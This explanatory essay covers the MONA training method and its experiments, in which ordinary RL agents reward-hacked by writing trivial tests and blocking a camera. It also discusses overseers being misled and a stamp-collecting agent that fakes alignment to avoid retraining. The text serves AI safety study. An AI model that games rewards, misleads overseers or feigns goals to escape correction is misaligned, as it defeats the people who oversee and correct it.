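A method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", brings expected later effects into the present score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, contrast it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximize the discounted sum of its immediate and later rewards. MONA keeps only the immediate reward and adds an overseer's judgement, so in state $s_i$ the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

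$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a research team or another model, and can take a long time to decide, but must not wait to see what the action leads to.

The careless cleaning at the plant saves 10 this year. An engineer who knows about solvents forecasts the clean-up bill and gives the plan an approval of −40. The total is −30, so the agent cleans the tanks properly, even though it gives no weight to what happens in twenty years. If the engineer has never heard of seepage, her approval is 0 and the agent cleans them carelessly.

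The engineer's scores thus take the future into account, but the agent doesn't optimize over it. Suppose the agent can tamper with the meter behind next month's cost report, in a way the engineer wouldn't recognize as tampering. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the good report raises later rewards, and training credits part of them to the tampering. Under MONA, training doesn't credit later rewards to earlier actions. The engineer sees the agent doing something odd to a meter and probably scores that lower than useful work.

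Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if its action can affect that quantity and, through it, what the agent maximizes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the immediate state, which affects the next state, and so on to the last. Each state produces a reward that counts toward what the agent maximizes, so the agent has a control incentive over every state and reward. Under MONA, the agent maximizes only the immediate reward and the approval, which both depend on the immediate state alone. It therefore has a control incentive over that state, reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward.

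The agent still seeks the overseer's approval, so it has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action. It could also start a longer scheme by accident if the first step scored well by itself. The theorem describes the incentives that training creates, which may differ from the trained agent's goals.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

To test the method, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests for the solution, which a separate copy of Gemini scored for correctness. It then wrote a program and received a score for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The tests' score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. (The prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.)

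The researchers used the same scores for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also used the program's score to reinforce the tests that came before the program.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents earned more of the reward they were trained on, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests the researchers held back.

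The MONA agent wrote decent tests, even though trivial ones would have been just as correct. David Lindner, a co-author, told Filan (2025) in an interview that the main reason was probably that the model scoring the tests favoured thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not try a scorer without that preference. The preference can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary agent had the same scorer and cheated anyway. But MONA still needed an overseer that at least slightly preferred the better tests.

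In the second experiment, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid and gets a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode as soon as it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. To set the approval, the researchers calculated how valuable each position would be to an agent that behaved as intended.

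In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) gives the final rates from the MONA team's released data. He also ran small trials in which approval came from two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating.

| Training | Cheats | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval calculated from the intended behaviour | 0% | 99.9% |
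| MONA, learned approval (best of Heath's trials) | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with imperfect approval. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and it failed at nearly everything, so it had little opportunity to cheat. He points out that longer training might make it more useful or bring the cheating back.

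Farquhar and colleagues had tested imperfect approval differently, by adding random noise to the calculated values and varying the number of steps over which the agent optimized. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but a longer horizon also made cheating more likely. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. In another run, they started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and it learned to stop. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering how to cheat.

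Lengthening an agent's horizon usually makes it more capable, but not always. In a three-step problem that researchers constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible total, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

### Who looks ahead?

MONA relies on the overseer for foresight, so its safety depends on how she decides what to approve. The most cautious overseer asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself. A less restrictive one asks how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task, which lets the agent follow plans that she could not carry out. She could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might correctly predict that the reported costs would be low without asking whether the figures would be true. If she let the plan run in the real plant and scored the result, the method would become ordinary reinforcement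 learning.

This advice conflicts with the hindsight training of Liang and colleagues, whose shop chatbot became more honest when ratings came after the purchase. Farquhar and colleagues argue that judging actions in advance will be safer for future superhuman systems, because ratings based on outcomes can reinforce long schemes that make the outcomes look good. The two methods address different failures. The chatbot lied within a single conversation, and the lie became apparent after the purchase. MONA does not prevent lies that win approval immediately.

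For slow harms, using an overseer is much more practical than lengthening the episode. An engineer can read about solvents and count their long-term damage in today's score, so nobody has to run the plant for twenty years to train the agent. But if she considers only this year's accounts, the agent will be as short-sighted as she is. If she works for the operator, she may also ignore the neighbours' sleep. A short-sighted agent is therefore safer mainly when its overseer looks far ahead, cares about the people affected, and reviews steps small enough to understand.

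An overseer can be misled even when she thinks carefully about where an AI's actions will lead. Filan put to Lindner an objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and an overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished work. She foresees that she will like the book, but not that this will be because its propaganda has persuaded her, so she approves the paragraph and thereby rewards the AI's first step towards the propaganda.

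Filan observed that the danger arises when an overseer foresees that a scheme will succeed but not how. She would have no reason to approve a scheme she didn't expect to succeed, and she would reject it if she saw the method. At the plant, the agent might propose a contractor who takes waste at half the usual price. The engineer correctly predicts lower costs and approves, without realizing that the contractor will dump the waste in a river. Lindner accepted that such cases are possible but thought them unlikely, and said his team had no general answer to how designers should construct approval.

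### Bad single steps and lost brilliance

MONA is meant to prevent schemes that need several steps, and it does little about a single bad action. In the programming experiment, an agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and printed the expected answer, which the researchers discouraged by penalizing long code. Lindner argues that such tricks are easier to catch than longer schemes because the agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer in one step. Designers can also make the steps smaller, but even a small step, such as opening one valve at a chemical plant, may cause a disaster.

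Another drawback is that agents may miss good plans that their overseers don't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

The loss may be smaller than this suggests, because people can often recognize a good idea that they would not have had themselves. If the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent performs at least as well as the expert. With ideal approval, it finds the best possible policy. Filan noted that commentators took AlphaGo's move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to measure how far it could surpass the amateur.

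In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating. They expected the method to become more valuable once agents could cheat without anyone noticing.

### How long-term goals could return

An agent trained only on short-term rewards may still come to care about the long term. *Non-myopia stories* describes an agent rewarded at the end of each day only for the stamps it collected that day. The agent might learn to want stamps in general, because that goal is simpler than wanting only that day's stamps. A language model might also start imitating a person, or a fictional AI, with plans for the coming years.

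Far-sighted approval could teach the agent to plan. Suppose a programmer scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will attract. An agent that learns to forecast user numbers will score well, and may come to choose features for their effect on the company's growth long after the episode ends. This is a particular worry for MONA, which depends on far-sighted approval. The control-incentive theorem doesn't rule out such planning, because the agent is maximizing only its present approval, and planning for growth is a good way to get it.

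Selection between agents can have a similar effect. Suppose a hundred stamp collectors train separately, and every fifty days engineers replace the worst fifty with copies of the best fifty. Each agent's own training rewards only the current day, but the copying favours agents that sacrifice a few stamps today for many more next week. David Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that adding an outer loop of this kind of selection sometimes made agents less short-sighted. One of their agents also learned to make some far-sighted choices without an outer loop. Engineers who try several training set-ups and keep the one with the best long-run results select in much the same way, though probably more weakly.

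The most worrying way that short-sighted training could produce a far-sighted agent is through deception. Suppose the stamp collector comes to want only blue stamps. It passes up stamps of other colours, so it gets less reward, and training will tend to change its goal. If it also cared about getting blue stamps after training, it could collect every colour for now to stop training from changing its goal. This would raise its reward immediately, so even short-sighted training might favour the far-sighted version. Training could instead teach the agent to want all stamps, as intended, and nobody knows which change would be easier.

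A far-sighted blue-stamp collector that understood the button test would press the button, even though doing so would lose it 9 points an episode. If it refused, its designers would learn that it looks ahead and would retrain it.
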